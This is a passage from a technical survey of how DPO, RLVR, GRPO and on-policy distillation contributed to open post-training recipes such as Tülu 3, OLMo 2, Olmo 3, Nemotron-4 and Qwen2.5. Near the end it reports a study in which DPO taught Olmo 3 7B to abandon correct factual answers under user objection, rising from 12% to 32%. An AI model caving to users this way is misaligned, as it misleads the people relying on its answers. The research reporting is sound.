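Meta published scores for its finished Llama models but not for the intermediate versions, so outsiders can't tell how much DPO contributed. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes intermediate scores for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and has released the model from each training stage along with the data and code. NVIDIA and Alibaba also used DPO, for Nemotron-4 340B and Qwen2.5, and described their recipes in some detail.

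DPO clearly improved most of these models, but most also had an online stage after it, and the teams had quite different reasons for using it.

### Tülu 2: DPO at 70 billion parameters

Before *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), nobody had shown publicly that DPO stayed stable on very large models. The team tested it on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran SFT on about 326,000 examples, many of them written by OpenAI's models, and finished with three epochs (passes through the data) of DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from various models with ratings from GPT-4. The DPO settings, including a learning rate of only $5 \times 10^{-7}$, came from Zephyr, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. To the team's surprise, they worked at all three sizes.

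DPO produced large gains on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate rose by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. Because GPT-4 had also rated the training answers, some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely.

The average over seven benchmarks rose by 1.6 points at 7B and 0.1 at 13B, and fell by 1.7 at 70B. The fall came from TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, where the 70B model dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. Without TydiQA, the 70B average would have risen by about one point.

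Ivison and colleagues didn't train a PPO version for comparison.

### Tülu 3: DPO with length normalization

Ai2's next recipe, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), started from Llama 3.1 and had three training stages. The first was SFT on about 939,000 prompts, and the second was DPO on 271,000 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B. Most of the answers in the pairs came from other models. The last stage was online, and the team called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that has since become standard.

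For the DPO stage they divided each log-ratio by the length of its answer in tokens, $|y|$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so long answers carry more weight. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the model raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The sums are 4 and 2, which gives a gap of 2 in favour of the preferred answer, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Length normalization divides each sum by the number of tokens, so both answers get 0.01 and the gap is zero. This matters because people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Normalization doesn't remove that bias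 from the data, so if the preferred answers are usually longer, the model can still learn to write long answers.

The normalization also changes the scale of $\beta$. When both answers have 500 tokens, Tülu 3's $\beta = 5$ gives exactly the same loss as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 5/500 = 0.01$, which penalizes drift less than the usual 0.1.

Lambert and colleagues chose this version after trying several losses on an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. The best length-normalized run reached 57.3, while ordinary DPO reached 55.2 and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, reached 52.9. This is weaker evidence for the normalization than it looks, because they tried six configurations of the length-normalized loss and only one of ordinary DPO, which ran for three epochs. The length-normalized loss scored 57.3 after one epoch but only 53.4 after three with the same learning rate and $\beta$,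 so ordinary DPO might also have done better with a single epoch.

### What each Tülu 3 stage added

For RLVR, the team used about 30,000 prompts: the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, plus instructions with constraints that a program can check. The team trained the model with PPO, using a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives scores after each stage.

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: RLVR | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: RLVR |
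|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

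DPO added 4.1 points to the average at 8B and 3.6 at 70B, while RLVR added 0.4 at 8B and nothing at 70B. At 8B, DPO training took 10 hours on 8 GPUs and RLVR took 65 hours on the same number, but the DPO figure excludes generating and judging the preference pairs.

The tenfold difference in average gain partly reflects which benchmarks were averaged, so it doesn't show that offline training was ten times as useful. AlpacaEval 2 alone supplied 43% of DPO's average gain at 8B and 54% at 70B. RLVR trained directly for only three of the twelve benchmarks. Its gains on those three totaled 6.3 points at 8B, or about half a point when averaged over all twelve. RLVR also started from a model that DPO had already improved, so the easiest gains may have been gone.

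Lambert and colleagues also set aside some benchmarks that they didn't look at during development. On those, the 8B model's average rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70B model's average rose from 41.0 to 44.4 after DPO and didn't change after RLVR. The pattern therefore holds on average, but not for mathematics, where much of DPO's gain didn't carry over to an unseen test. DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points but its DeepMind Mathematics score by only 0.7. RLVR then raised the two scores by 1.7 and 2.4 points. The team suspects that formatting limited the gains on the new test, since the models had learned to write answers in LaTeX even where LaTeX didn't suit it.

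The 405B model gained more from the online stage. Its average score rose by 2.1 points with DPO and by another 1.1 with RLVR, which used only the MATH problems. DPO lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3 in just 75 training steps. The team ran out of compute before the score levelled off.

### What Ai2 tried and dropped

Ai2 also tried rejection sampling for Tülu 3, but the gains were too small to justify the compute. Rejection sampling worked much better when the judge could also choose the original answer from the SFT data, which suggests that the new answers were often worse than the originals. Lambert and colleagues thought strong judges were vital and found that public models often chose badly.

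Online DPO did no better when the Tülu 3 team tried it on mathematics problems. Starting from a DPO checkpoint, they generated new pairs of answers and used a reward model to judge them. After 200,000 answers, GSM8K had improved little or not at all and MATH had got worse. RLVR was also online and improved both benchmarks at 8B, so online training alone doesn't explain the poor result. The difference may lie in the reward, because RLVR checked the final answer while online DPO relied on a learned reward model. The team didn't pursue online DPO far enough to settle this.

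### OLMo 2: the same recipe on a different base model

OLMo 2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Ai2's own pretrained models, so its results help show whether the pattern depends on Llama. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports scores for four model sizes. The RL stage used PPO at 7B and 13B and GRPO at 1B and 32B. The table lists these scores alongside those of the other Ai2 models. The Olmo 3 rows show unweighted average scores across the 17 benchmarks published for the Think models and the 20 published for the Instruct models. Each model family was evaluated on its own set of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

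| Model | Average after SFT | Added by DPO | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | +4.1 | +0.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | +4.5 | +0.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 | +5.4 | +1.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 | +7.1 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 62.2 | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.7 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
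| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (longer RL) | 69.7 | +2.0 | +4.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 43.2 | +6.9 | +3.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 52.1 | +9.3 | +4.8 |

DPO again added more than RL at every size of OLMo 2. RL's net gain for the 32B model was zero because a 6.0-point drop in the safety score cancelled gains of 2.9 points on MATH, 1.9 on GSM8K and 1.8 on IFEval.

The 13B model needed three RL runs. After the first, it scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the team trained it again, first only on GSM8K problems and then only on MATH problems. Part of its 1.4-point gain therefore came from extra training aimed at two of the ten benchmarks.

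### Olmo 3: DPO before a longer RL stage

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes two main lines of models. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RL, and the Instruct line starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. A third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies RL straight to the pretrained model.

The RL stage was much larger than before, using about 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct. The prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and another language model judged the chat answers. The algorithm is a version of GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, and it drops groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

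RL improved scores more than DPO when it ran for longer. Olmo 3 Think 32B gained an average of 2.0 points from DPO and 1.7 from 750 steps of RL. Ai2 then continued the run to 2,300 steps, which raised the RL gain to 4.6 points, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, DPO had lowered the score from 37.0 to 34.4, while RL raised it to 47.6 after 750 steps and 68.1 after 2,300. The team stopped for lack of compute while scores were still rising. On the AIME 2025 competition, DPO raised the Instruct 32B model's score from 8.2 to 23.3, and RL then raised it to 57.9.

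The RL gains in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 therefore seem to have been small at least partly because the RL runs were short and narrow. The base models and benchmarks changed too, so the table doesn't show how much this mattered.

RL also reversed some of DPO's gains. DPO raised Think 32B's score on AlpacaEval, a measure of chat quality, from the SFT model's 69.1 to 78.6. The score then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of RL and to 69.1 in the finished model, after 2,300 steps.

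Ai2 ran one comparison that comes close to what a test of parity needs. It started from the same 7B Think SFT model and trained it with DPO only, with RL only, or with DPO followed by RL. The RL runs lasted 1,000 steps. These are the averages over ten benchmarks, with two of the ten shown separately:

| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
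| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Offline DPO finished 0.8 points ahead of online RL from the same starting point, but this is limited evidence that offline training can match online training. The gap is small, and each score comes from a single evaluation run. The two methods also learned from different information, since the preferred answers in the DPO pairs came from a much larger model, Qwen3 32B. RL was probably far from finished at 1,000 steps, judging by the 32B run.

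Starting RL from the DPO model gave the best result, 2.2 points higher than starting it from the SFT model. Ai2 found that the benefit of starting from the DPO model depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, which RL didn't improve, the DPO model kept its lead. On Omega, a mathematics test that RL trained for directly, both starting points ended up level. On AIME 2025, RL brought the SFT model close to the DPO model but not past it.

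This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that too much SFT and DPO restricted Llama 4's exploration during RL. Ai2's DPO model did have lower entropy than its SFT model, but it solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts at each, so RL had more correct solutions to reinforce. DPO on answers from a stronger model can apparently help a model solve more problems even if its answers become less varied. Meta used different DPO data, so both findings could be right.

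For the Instruct models, Ai2 chose the DPO data with RL in mind. In chat pairs, it limited how much longer the preferred answer could be than the rejected one, which lowered some mathematics scores after DPO but led to better models after RL. A DPO checkpoint with a higher score is therefore not always the better starting point for RL. The team guesses that a more concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer during 7B training.

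### Nemotron-4 340B: matching the size of the reward gap

The Nemotron-4 340B technical report (2024) describes a recipe in which NVIDIA ran SFT twice, first on code and then on general tasks, then DPO, and then three rounds of a new method called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). The recipe had no PPO or GRPO stage.

RPO addresses a weakness in DPO. A preference pair records which answer was preferred but not by how much, so DPO pushes down a rejected answer that was nearly as good just as it does a terrible one. NVIDIA saw DPO overfit in long runs, with the model improving on one benchmark while getting worse on another. It added an SFT term on the preferred answer, as Meta did for Llama 3, and then used RPO to make use of the reward model's scores.

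Let $a$ be the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, including $\beta$, and let $b$ be the gap between the reward model's scores for the same answers, times a constant $\eta$:

$$a = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad b = \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss measures how far apart the preference probabilities implied by $a$ and $b$ are:

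$$L_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b) \log \frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big) \log \frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

The loss's derivative with respect to $a$ is $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$, so training widens the policy's gap when it is smaller than the reward gap and narrows it when it is larger. With $\eta = 1$, the target probability is 55% for a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 and 95% for one whose scores differ by 3. IPO also sets a target gap, but uses the same one for every pair. As $b$ grows without limit, $\sigma(b)$ approaches 1 and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(a)$, which is ordinary DPO, so DPO in effect treats every reward gap as infinite.

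DPO made little difference to Nemotron's scores. Over the three RPO rounds, IFEval rose from 61.7 to 79.9, and MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, rose from 7.90 to 8.22. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. NVIDIA also used a larger and differently filtered dataset for RPO than for DPO, so RPO's formula can't account for all of the 18-point gain on IFEval.

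### Qwen2.5: offline for checkable skills, online for preferences

The Qwen team at Alibaba used offline and online training for different skills. According to the Qwen2.5 technical report (2024), the team first ran SFT on more than a million examples, then DPO on mathematics, code, instruction following and logic. For DPO, the SFT model generated new answers, which the team checked by running code or matching known solutions. The team used answers that passed as preferred responses and those that failed as rejected ones, which gave about 150,000 pairs for one epoch of training.

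The final stage used GRPO, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model. It targeted qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. Training started with the prompts on which the reward model's scores varied most.

Tülu 3 did almost the reverse, using offline DPO for general preferences and online RL for answers a program could check, although some of its DPO pairs also targeted precise instruction following. The Qwen team reasoned that reward models are unreliable for mathematics and code, so it made sense to prepare and verify those training signals in advance. But the same checks can run during training, as RLVR showed within months. Ai2 avoided learned reward models in its final RL stage because adding their scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier.

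Both recipes produced strong models, so neither kind of task obviously required offline or online data at 2024 scale. The Qwen team published no scores between its training stages, and neither team tested the opposite assignment on the same base model. The later trend favours Ai2's approach, at least for reasoning. Qwen3 (2025) used online RL for mathematics and code and dropped the DPO stage.

### Three things "relied on DPO" can mean

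A team might have chosen DPO because it did better than an online method in the team's own comparison, because it is simple and takes little compute, or because it prepares a model for online training. Only a published comparison is direct evidence about whether DPO matches online methods.

| Recipe | Order of stages | Main reason for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | SFT, DPO | Cost and simplicity |
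| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Cost and simplicity |
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Cost and simplicity, taken over from Tülu 3 |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RL | Preparation for online training |
| Nemotron-4 340B | SFT, DPO, RPO | A comparison, but only between offline methods |
| Qwen2.5 | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Preparation for online training |

Ivison and colleagues say they used DPO in Tülu 2 because of "the simplicity of its implementation." For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues write that they "prioritized simplicity and efficiency in experimentation" over more resource-intensive work on methods like PPO. They also ran PPO, which came close to DPO, but they describe that setup as untuned and base their choice on the resources required. OLMo 2 adopted the Tülu 3 recipe, including DPO.

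Olmo 3 is the clearest case of DPO as preparation for RL, since Ai2 tested RL with and without DPO first and kept the better starting point. Qwen2.5 is a less clear case because its DPO stage came before an online stage but trained different skills, so it was more than preparation. Nemotron-4 340B is the hardest to classify. NVIDIA kept RPO because it improved on the DPO model, but both methods learned from pairs prepared in advance, so the comparison doesn't test offline training against online RL.

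Llama 3 is the only well-known recipe whose developers say they chose DPO because it beat PPO, but Meta didn't publish the scores. The other recipes are better evidence that DPO gives good results for the resources it uses than that it matches online training.

### After DeepSeek-R1: specialists and on-policy distillation

DeepSeek-R1 changed the standard recipe in January 2025 by making large-scale RL the main source of improvement. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, writes that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main driver of progress in 18 months. Slides for one of those talks, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), include an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.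 DPO's low compute requirements matter less when most of the compute goes to RL.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, explain that training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one large RL run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Several laboratories now train a separate specialist model for each area and merge them. This also lets different teams in a big organization work in parallel.

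The merging method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Each specialist, or teacher, goes through SFT and then RL in its own area. A single student model then writes answers to prompts from all the areas, and for each prompt $x$ the relevant teacher $\pi_{T(x)}$ supplies the training signal. The student minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{T(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

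where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. If the student gives a bad next step a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the loss pushes that step down at exactly that point. GRPO, with one reward for the whole answer, would give every token the same advantage. This is the same backward divergence that BOND uses, with a specialist in place of the best-of-n distribution.

The method is online because the student learns from its own answers, as with Meta's Muse Glimmer. SFT on the specialists' answers would show the student only situations that the specialists got into. The method also depends on teachers trained with RL.

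Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, using about six specialist teachers. DeepSeek V4 followed in April and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, each with more than ten. NVIDIA ran the process twice, updating the teachers for the second run. It had trained Nemotron-4 340B on prepared pairs two years earlier, but Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from its own answers.

DeepSeek made a similar change within a few months. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialist models with RL, used SFT to distil them into one model and finished with GRPO on a mix of tasks. For V4, it distilled the specialists using answers the student generated itself. Lambert and Timbers give no scores for the two approaches, so the change is evidence that DeepSeek preferred the newer one but doesn't show how much it gained.

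Not all labs have switched. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 trains three specialists with RL, merges them through SFT on their reasoning and then runs RL again. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 use SFT followed by RL. All of these recipes include an online stage, and in most of them it is large.

### What DPO and filtering still do

Lambert and Timbers don't name DPO as a stage in any of their outlines of the 2026 models, although the older-style recipes used to train MiMo-V2-Flash's specialists could include it. Its clearest remaining role in open models is as a low-compute step between SFT and RL, as in Olmo 3. Researchers who need a fully open pipeline still use it this way. For example, *WildTrace* (October 2026), a study on detecting training data, trains models through Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and GRPO stages, with one epoch of DPO at $\beta = 5$.

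Filtering has remained more useful, mostly in support of RL. Microsoft trains a model to imitate the reasoning of specialist models trained with RL, much as DeepSeek used rejection sampling for R1. Developers also filter the prompts used in RL. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, Ai2 removed problems that the starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

Marin, an open project led by the non-profit Open Athena, released Snowball in October 2026. Snowball is a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of which are active for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) traces the released version through 14 post-trained models, which the team connected by SFT, RLVR, model merging and final-token preference optimization. The team did not use ordinary DPO for these steps, but final-token preference optimization is a relative of it that uses pairs differing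 only in their final token, so it can correct a specific habit without retraining on whole answers.

Snowball ranked slightly ahead of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on Marin's benchmarks, with a mean rank of 8.13 against 8.93, but the difference would have to exceed 4.14 to be significant. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Most intermediate checkpoints got worse on at least one benchmark even as the overall result improved, so the value of any one method in the recipe depends heavily on the steps before and after it.

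## Preference data from stronger models in place of the model's own answers

Most of the answers in Tülu 3's preference pairs came from other models, many of them much stronger than the 8B model being trained. PPO and GRPO normally train a policy only on its own answers and their scores. So when offline DPO on a stronger model's answers matches online training, fresh samples from the policy may add little, or the stronger model's answers may have made up for their absence.

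### From UltraFeedback to Tülu 3

The usual method for building these pairs comes from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes. GPT-4 rated the answers instead of people, but its ratings predicted human choices fairly well. A reward model trained only on the UltraFeedback dataset was over 6 points more accurate on human preference benchmarks than earlier open reward models.

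Hugging Face's chat model Zephyr made the dataset popular in late 2023. Its developers ran DPO on pairs of answers that the model in training had not written. For each prompt, they took the top-rated of four answers as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

Lambert and colleagues updated this pipeline for Tülu 3. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a newer pool and had GPT-4o rate each model's answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged the four ratings, then used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one.

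The choice of judge made little difference. With the same 10,000 prompts and answers, DPO models averaged 57.3 when GPT-4o rated the answers and 56.6 when the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B did. The answers seem to have mattered more. Models trained on Tülu 3's final mix of preference pairs outscored those trained on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the gap was wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B model they were training.

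### Mixing in the model's own answers

Lambert and colleagues built two sets of preference pairs from the prompts they had already used for SFT. Other models wrote both answers in each of the 96,911 pairs in the first set. The second set had 19,444 pairs, which they called "on-policy", but only one answer in each pair came from the Tülu 3 SFT model. That model therefore wrote about 8% of the answers in the two sets.

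Lambert and colleagues tested whether including some of the model's own answers helps by training on three versions of the preference data. In one, other models wrote everything. In another, every pair included an answer from the 8B SFT model. The third mixed the two so that each model contributed equally. Including the model's own answers gave a higher average than the purely off-policy set. The preference mixes they list from this stage of development scored between 60.5 and 62.3, so choices about data rarely moved the average by more than two points.

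It isn't clear why the model's own answers helped. The pool included 70-billion-parameter models, so the 8B model's answer was probably the rejected one in most pairs. Training on such a pair corrects something the model actually does, which is the usual argument for on-policy data. It also moves the model towards a stronger model's answer, and the test can't separate the two effects.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the stronger models' answers with the model's own. They also started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. They trained one model on unmodified UltraFeedback. For a second, the SFT model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the one a reward model scored highest became the preferred answer. The second model won 52.7% of comparisons with the first. After another round of training, with answers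 from the improved model, the win rate over the first model was 58.6%.

The first gain is small, but it means the model lost nothing when its own best answers replaced the pool's. But the new reward model also brought in outside information, and the second round added more training, so the 58.6% isn't due only to newer answers.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answers in DPO don't have to be better than what the model already writes, as they would if DPO worked by copying good answers. On this view, the model learns from the difference in quality within each pair (the "delta"), which gives it a direction to move in even if both answers are weak.

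A toy experiment illustrates the idea. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, because the model had learned to write more headings and the data set no limit. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1.

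A second experiment, using ordinary answers, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on the reversed preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but no preferred answer was better than what the model could already produce.

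Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data without strong models. They kept the prompts and the 8B SFT model, but one small model wrote all the preferred answers and a smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. They needed no judge because they assumed the larger model's answers were better. GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption on 80.5% of the pairs it checked. In the table, "teacher" means the model that wrote the preferred answers.

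| Preference data | Average of 11: student | Average of 11: teacher | GSM8K: student | GSM8K: teacher | MATH: student | MATH: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 39.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
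| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | many models | 84.2 | many models | 42.6 | many models |

The best small-model pairs matched the original data, which had relied on 70-billion-parameter models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. The GSM8K results support the hypothesis well, because the student improved by 3.8 points with a teacher that scored almost 10 points lower, which is hard to explain by imitation. The MATH results don't support it well. The teachers were "weak" only on average, and all of them were already better than the student at MATH, with the most successful one scoring twice as high.

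Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that results improved as the average quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B and 14B models, made the student worse than the SFT model. In these cases DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Both were far better than the student's own, so the student may have been unlearning good behaviour. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that, in reasoning tasks, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

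Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the true parameters. Training on the contrast moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and the useful part of that movement is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, this is 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are far worse than the student. The student improves unless the teachers' mistakes align with its own, which is unlikely in high dimensions. But two language models from the same family may well share mistakes with each other and with the student, so the proof is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee.

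### Olmo 3's pairs and what else they taught

For Olmo 3, Ai2 had SFT data that no longer improved the model through further SFT. *Olmo 3* describes how the team got a training signal from these answers by pairing them with much worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the preference set for the 7B Instruct model. The set has 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

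Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B differ in how often they give in to a user's objections, as well as in quality. Blank and colleagues had the user object after a model answered a factual question correctly, then counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The 32B model did so 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate was 35% after training only on pairs that preferred the larger model's answer to the smaller model's, and 0.6% when the labels on those pairs were swapped.

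Blank and colleagues found no pair in which a model caved in to a user's objection, and only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn. Across 15 models trained on different pairings of teachers, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of caving in explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. So DPO taught the student whatever distinguished the larger model from the smaller one, including this unwanted habit.

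Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the same mechanism can ruin the training signal. If the preferred answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from another, a superficial habit can identify the winner. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and $p_r$ of the second's. Someone who looked only at that feature would pick the winner with accuracy

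$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a formatting feature appears in 80% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones, choosing the answer with that feature, and guessing when both or neither have it, picks the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. In one dataset, formatting alone perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers to GSM8K problems.

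Their results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues. Training OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data, in which a judge compared answers from many models, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When the answers in every pair came from the same two models, its score fell by 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of the two models. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with two fixed models than with the judged data. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than using two fixed models for three of the four students tested, but the gains were still much smaller than with the judged data.

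Geng and colleagues had matched the results of the original preference data on OLMo 2 7B, at 55.0 against 54.8, so the delta learning hypothesis can hold within this model family. The two studies used different student sizes and generating models, and neither tested the other's combination. Delta learning works in some settings, but I wouldn't rely on it for a new pair of models without testing it against judged data.

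### Coverage: what the data leave open

A fixed dataset contains only some of the answers a policy could give, whoever wrote them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of this limit in terms of "coverage", meaning how well the data represent the answers the trained policy may produce.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is good, B is worse and C is nonsense. The reference model gives A and B about half the time each and C one time in a million, so the preference data contain only A and B. People prefer A three times out of four. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then wants the odds of A against B to be 3 to 1, and both of these policies satisfy it exactly:

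| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 75% | 25% | about 0% | Lowest possible | 0.13 nats |
| Second policy | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | Lowest possible | 12 nats |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies because it only compares A with B. In online training, the second policy would generate C nine times out of ten and incur a very large KL penalty. That penalty would push the policy away from C even if the reward model had never been trained on C, provided the reward model didn't give C an extremely high score.

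Song and colleagues turn this into a theorem, assuming that the training answers come from the reference model. Coverage means that some constant $C$ bounds the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt and answer. DPO's guarantee needs this to hold for every policy the training might return. Online RLHF (a reward model followed by reinforcement learning) needs it only for policies near the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL can't exceed $2R/\beta$, so more distant policies don't matter.

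The theorem covers worst cases, but real models don't treat answers as unrelated, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C, for better or worse. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO learns to favour the best answer even though that answer never appears in the data. Delta learning depends on this kind of generalization, and the 81 headings are an example of it with nothing to limit it.

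They also tested the idea with HyPO, a hybrid method that runs DPO on fixed pairs and applies a KL penalty to answers the policy has just written. On Reddit summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and the KL fell from 69 to 49. At 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Nobody scores the new answers, so they added no preference information, and sampling helped simply by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

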